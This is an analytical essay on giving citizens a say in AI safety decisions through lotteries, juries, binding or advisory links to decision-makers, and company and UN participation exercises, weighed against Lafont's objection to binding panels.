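1. Wealthy and well-organised groups try to turn every public institution to their own advantage.
2. Elected politicians and permanent officials are exposed to this pressure for years, because they need donations, allies or a future job.
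3. People chosen by lot for a short task are harder to influence. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, and they have no career in politics to protect.
4. This advantage shrinks when the task is broad. A panel that writes policy on a complex subject depends on the people who set its agenda, brief it and draft its proposals, and interest groups can influence all of them.
5. Lotteries are therefore most useful for narrow decisions about the conduct of powerful people, especially where insiders would be judging themselves.

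A citizens' panel on AI safety could work something like a jury. Thirty people might spend four days deciding whether a company had kept to its own risk threshold when it released a model. A public advocate would present the case against the company, and the company would reply. The panel would need to write only its verdict and reasons.

This argument fits the evidence from the two EU panels well. The organisers had the most influence where the task was vaguest. Members wrote "visions" about a huge subject and relied on others for nearly everything they knew about it. The argument is harder to reconcile with the view that panels are best at stating values, such as how much risk to accept, since stating values is a broad task. One answer is to narrow the task by asking a panel to choose between three thresholds, each with a committed advocate, although somebody still has to pick the three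 thresholds.

Officials can also use a panel as cover for a decision they have already made, which Petit and Oleart call "citizenwashing". An oversight jury is harder to use this way than an assembly that writes vision statements, because a jury can say no and its verdict is hard to reinterpret. But if officials choose which cases the jury hears, they can send it the ones they expect the company to win. The company could then advertise that a citizens' jury had approved its safety record, even if the worst case never reached a jury.

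A panel that contradicts the government may still be useful to it. The South Korean panel on the Shin-Gori reactors went against President Moon's promise to stop building them, which looks like a real check on power. But stopping would have been expensive by then, so the verdict may also have given Moon an honourable way out of his promise. Both explanations fit the facts, and the panel may have done its job well in either case.

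Bagg's argument rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, since nobody has run oversight juries alongside policy-writing assemblies to compare how often interest groups capture them. His proposal also needs a rule that prevents the people under review from choosing the cases. If a company releases 12 models in two years, a public draw could pick three of them for a jury, and a petition with enough signatures could add a fourth, so the company would not know in advance which releases it would have to defend.

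## Carrying the result into the decision

If a citizens' jury finds that a company broke its own risk threshold, somebody still has to act on the verdict. The company could withdraw the model, or it could do nothing. The best time to settle how it will respond is before the jury meets, when the company doesn't yet know what the verdict will be.

### Five kinds of link

| Link | What the decision-maker must do | What it needs in law | What it needs inside a company |
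|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duty to answer | Accept or reject each recommendation in public, with reasons, by a fixed date | A statute that names who answers, and a court that can order a missing answer | A published rule, and an outsider who can enforce it |
| Forced vote | Hold a vote on the recommendation | A change to parliament's rules, or a referendum law | A bylaw that puts the recommendation on the board's agenda and publishes how each director voted |
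| Binding rule | Obey | A statute that gives the panel's decision legal force, if the constitution allows it | A clause in the certificate of incorporation |
| Standing review panel | Open its records and respond to findings | A budget, access to documents and a right to publish | The same rights by contract, with money the company can't withhold |

Since 2019, the law in Belgium's German-speaking Community, a region of roughly 80,000 people, has required politicians to respond to citizens' panels. A permanent council of 24 citizens chooses subjects for the panels, whose members are drawn by lot. Members of parliament and the responsible minister must discuss each panel's recommendations in public and give reasons for any they reject. The council then tracks what the politicians do, so it also serves as a standing review panel.

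A rule that binds a company to a panel's decision is much harder to create than a duty to respond to it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where the board runs a company unless a statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If a chief executive merely announces that the company will obey a panel, the board can later reverse that commitment.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on whether a particular post stays up, unless following them would break the law. On Meta's general policies, it can only make recommendations, to which the company has to respond. Meta therefore handed many small decisions to the board and kept the large ones. An AI company could do the same by letting a panel decide how a chatbot discusses politics while keeping every release decision for itself.

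For most AI safety decisions, a duty to answer, backed by a default, seems the best place to start. The board can reject a recommended limit, but if it has not replied within 30 days, the limit applies until it does.

*Uptake*, or what the decision-maker did with the recommendations, is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a regulator accepts 12 of a panel's 20 recommendations and announces an uptake of 60%. If nine of the 12 were already in its plans, only 11 of the 20 recommendations required a change of plan, and the regulator accepted three of those, or 27%. Outsiders can calculate this second figure only if the regulator published its plans before the panel met.

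### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

In August 2025 OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choice. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English.

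The participants ranked answers but did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had a reasoning model apply the Spec's rules to rank the same answers, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure does not measure approval of the rules. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model's earlier training on human preference data probably brought its rankings closer to people's own. If the figure is based on comparing answers two at a time, random choices would produce 50% agreement.

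Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposals. A reasoning model searched for patterns of disagreement and tested which new wording would reduce them, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

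OpenAI's staff then decided what to do with the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives three outcomes, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same ones:

| Outcome | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | State that models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | The old wording was unclear |
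| Refused | Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale |
| Deferred | Allow erotica for consenting adults | It needs more research and safeguards |

The refusal is defensible, because a single tailored message may look harmless and the danger comes from someone sending millions of them. But OpenAI had designed the exercise so that participants judged each answer in isolation, which let it set aside their preference over a risk it had not asked them to consider. A citizens' panel could have heard about mass targeting first and then decided whether it still wanted the change.

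The exercise also gave people the least influence over the rules that matter most for safety. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the rules that users and developers cannot override include those against contributing to catastrophic harm. Any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff approves the final version. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but people outside the company cannot vote on them and are not entitled to a response.

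The exercise did not cover the Preparedness Framework, the separate document that governs decisions about dangerous capabilities. Participants therefore had some influence on how a released model responds, but none on whether OpenAI releases it.

### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further by training a model on principles that members of the public had written. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 Americans, chosen to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

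Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, including seven based on Anthropic's existing constitution for its models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

One statement they removed was that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. AI agents can now send emails, so the same suggestion would need a proper answer today.

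To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then multiplied the chances that a member of each group would agree:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B).

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If 95% of A and 40% of B support a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 85% support in both groups (0.7225) would have just missed it.

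This rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but it removes nearly everything the groups disagree on. That is acceptable for a list of shared principles but would be useless for choosing between a 14-day and a 60-day wait, because neither answer is likely to get 85% support from both groups.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. Huang and colleagues found that the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested and did equally well in language, mathematics, and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. The researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, so the results are good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the model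 does what the public asked.

The experiment gave the public no lasting role. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution. According to Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the public. This is her account, not the company's, and she is campaigning for public involvement. She also says that in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interview nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, about subjects such as how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The company can clearly reach many people quickly, but it has not promised to change anything because of their answers.

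### Government consultations in three countries

Governments are supposed to answer to the public. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open release of the weights of powerful models | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Safe and responsible AI |
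| Time to comment | About five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | About two months in 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 were public |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of public responses) |
| What followed | A report that mentioned the consultation | A final roadmap six days after the deadline | An interim response after five months |

The American consultation came closest to an AI safety decision. The government asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which few people could answer in full. Anonymous commenters strongly supported open models, and the government's report in July 2024 recommended against restricting them for the time being. However, the report did not show how the comments had influenced it, and officials might have reached the same conclusion without them.

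In Colombia, the ministry published its draft two days before the consultation opened and left it out of the announcement. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. But six days is very little time for a careful analysis, and the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes that came from the public.

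Australia did more. It held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller roundtables, and its response linked public concerns to planned measures. One was a temporary expert group that advised on AI guardrails until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This is convincing for Colombia but probably too harsh on Australia, which could point to a measure that people had asked for. They also criticise all three because less than 1% of the population responded, but the percentage matters less than who responded. In a country of 50 million, a well-chosen panel of 500, or 0.001% of the population, would represent the country better than 50,000 volunteers.

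Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people, on average across member countries, thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. Such low expectations may discourage people from commenting, which would leave only those who are paid to do it.

### The record in Ireland and France

Ireland has one of the most traceable records of any country that uses citizens' panels, because changing its constitution requires a referendum. Voters have decided six proposals that followed a panel:

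| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | Accepted with 62% |
| 2015 | Lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21 | Rejected with 73% |
| 2018 | Lift the constitutional ban on abortion | Accepted with 66% |
| 2018 | Remove the offence of blasphemy | Accepted with 65% |
| 2024 | Extend the definition of the family beyond marriage | Rejected with 68% |
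| 2024 | Replace a clause on women's duties in the home with one on care | Rejected with 74% |

Voters enacted half of the proposals that reached a ballot. They enacted a smaller share of all recommendations, because the government decides which ones to put to a vote. For example, the first panel recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government never held a referendum on it. Thirty-three of that panel's 100 members were politicians, which may have helped its proposals in parliament.

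Even if a public vote has to be held, it may not be on the panel's wording. The assembly behind the 2024 proposals wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support it. The result therefore doesn't show whether voters would have accepted the assembly's version.

Emmanuel Macron promised to pass the proposals of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation, but no law required him to do so. When the 150 members presented 149 proposals in June 2020, he immediately rejected three. Ministries and parliament weakened many others. Reporterre, an environmental news site, calculated in 2021 that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged. The government's own figure was much higher because it included proposals adopted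 in part.

The Irish and French shares are not comparable because the Irish figure counts referendums and the French figure counts proposals of every size. But in both countries, outsiders can trace whether a panel's recommendation became law, became a weaker law or was rejected. No AI company has yet let the public trace recommendations this way for a decision to train or release a model.

### When the decision cannot wait

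The lay bodies in Cambridge and South Korea took three to four months, whereas a company may decide on a release within days of seeing the test results. A panel can still influence that decision if it sets the limit in advance:

1. The panel chooses a risk threshold and a safety margin, and decides what a company must do if a model exceeds them.
2. Specialists translate the threshold into test results that evaluators can check.
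3. A law or the company's charter states who runs the tests and who receives the results.
4. If a model exceeds the limit, the company has to wait. Nobody needs to call a meeting.
5. If the tests are inconclusive or the danger is new, the company also waits, but only for a fixed period.
6. A new panel reviews the limit every year.

British monetary policy works in a similar way. The government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England sets interest rates on its own. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. However, an independent statistics office measures inflation, while AI companies mostly test their own models. A limit set in advance depends on accurate measurement, so the evaluators in the third step need to be independent of the company.

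The fifth step deals with cases that the panel did not foresee. A *standing panel* that can be recalled, like Frazier's two-year council, could help. Suppose 60 members have already studied the subject and the organiser can bring 15 of them together online within three days. If the full panel would split 36 to 24, a random group of 15 has about an 18% chance of producing a majority for the smaller side. That is too unreliable for a final decision on a release, but reliable enough to let the group extend the wait by, say, 30 days while the full panel meets.

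Members of a standing panel need pay and regular briefings even in months when nothing happens. Companies will also learn who the members are, so short terms and staggered replacement matter more than for a panel that meets only once.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's plan of August 2026 deals with speed on a global scale. She would prefer assemblies in as many countries as possible, followed by a global one, but fears that there may not be enough time. She therefore proposes three tiers, in which slower processes correct the results of faster ones:

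1. **A global consultation through chatbots.** ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months, and show where regions disagree.
2. **An online deliberation.** People would discuss the draft with one another in small groups with AI facilitators, and correct both the text and the reasons given for it.
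3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly. It could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

This order would give the public some result even if the slower tiers came too late. The companies can also reach more people than any government. Landemore reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026.

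She concedes several weaknesses. The users of these products are not a representative sample of humanity, so the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She cites The Economist's comparison of 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and tended to reflect less moral diversity than exists in the world. If a single model wrote the draft, outsiders could check the draft only against the explanation from the company that built the model. Several models in dialogue would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all of them.

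Landemore answers the first concession by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this instead of discarding the documents. But that correction took more than 130 years in the United States, which makes it an odd precedent for a plan that assumes there may not be enough time.

She also overstates how well the first tier has been tested when she writes that Anthropic's researchers have already proved it can work and scale. They trained one model on the views of about 1,000 Americans. That falls far short of producing a text that most of the world would accept, and the interviews with 81,000 users did not try to produce one.

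The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She admits that many signatories violate the declaration daily. She expects that refusing to take part would hurt a country or company, which could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. Other countries would have to agree on such penalties, and they have not done so.

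A broad statement of what AI should never do also wouldn't tell a company whether to release a particular model. Whoever turned it into risk thresholds would make many of the important choices. The plan seems more useful for choosing the questions that national panels should answer than for answering them.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Landemore sees the UN as the natural host for a global assembly. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

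The organisers had also received over 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. Like any open consultation, this one reached people who were already following the subject.

The Citizens' Track on AI campaign asks the bodies that govern AI to create "docking points", places in their procedures where they must hear and consider the results of public deliberations. It also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that would connect them to global talks. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the campaign is modelled on a global citizens' track on climate, which began at the COP30 climate conference.

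So far the campaign has made more progress in organising itself than in gaining a formal role. It held a session during a day of events around the Dialogue, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a workshop the campaign ran on 8 July at the UN's Geneva headquarters on the next practical steps. The campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of July and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. CADE's account of the Dialogue's official summary lists cooperation with many kinds of stakeholders among the main themes but does not mention a citizens' track.

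The campaign's next opportunities are an AI summit in Geneva in 2027 and the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In November, new co-chairs were working on a roadmap for the New York meeting, according to Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), so they can still add a formal place for citizens' input. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not decide on the training or release of any model. Even a formal place there would only give citizens influence over what governments discuss, which is closer to advice than to any of the stronger links.

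### Does a panel ask everyone else to obey blindly?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that some of the stronger links would make decisions less democratic. Her argument in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, people should be able to see the laws they live under as their own. They need to hear the reasons for a law and have a chance to challenge them.
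2. A citizens' panel is valuable because its members learn and change their minds.
3. Once they have done so, they no longer think like the public they came from.
4. People outside the panel have not heard the evidence, so they cannot know whether they would have reached the same conclusion. They also can't vote the members out.
5. If the panel's decision is binding, everyone else has to defer to it blindly.

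The third step is the most troubling for supporters of panels. They claim that members speak for the public because they resemble it, and that deliberation improves members' opinions. But the more deliberation changes those opinions, the less members resemble the public in what they think, which is the resemblance that matters.

Fishkin would answer that a panel represents what the public would think if it were well informed. Lafont objects that a person has not agreed to something merely because she might have agreed to it under better conditions. An official could justify almost any decision by saying "you would support this if you had read what I have read."

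Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren, two political theorists, defend a more modest kind of deference. Nobody has time to study every issue, so people rely on others, and they can have good reasons for doing so. A panel member is easier to trust than a lobbyist or a party spokesman because, as Bagg also points out, she has no political career to protect. This trust isn't blind as long as people can find out who was on the panel, what it heard and how divided it was.

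Another reply is that the public already defers to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose decisions it can neither see nor reverse, so a binding panel would be an improvement. But a legislature would be an improvement too, so this is a reason not to leave decisions to companies rather than a reason to prefer a panel. Legislators also decide things that most voters have not studied, though voters can remove them at the next election.

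Lafont would keep panels, and she thinks they should inform and provoke public debate, for instance by showing that a majority view does not hold up under a closer look at the evidence. Oregon has used panels this way. About two dozen voters chosen by lot study a ballot measure, and the state sends their findings to every household so that the public can consider them before voting on the measure.

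Her objection therefore has little force when a panel only gives advice or when decision-makers must respond to its recommendations. Letting a panel force a vote answers most of the objection if voters or their elected representatives do the voting. The objection applies fully when the panel's decision is binding. In AI safety, it also applies to any panel that relies on confidential test results, because other people would have to take its members' word for the results. A panel that sets a limit in advance from public evidence avoids this problem, because everyone else can read the same evidence and argue for a different limit.
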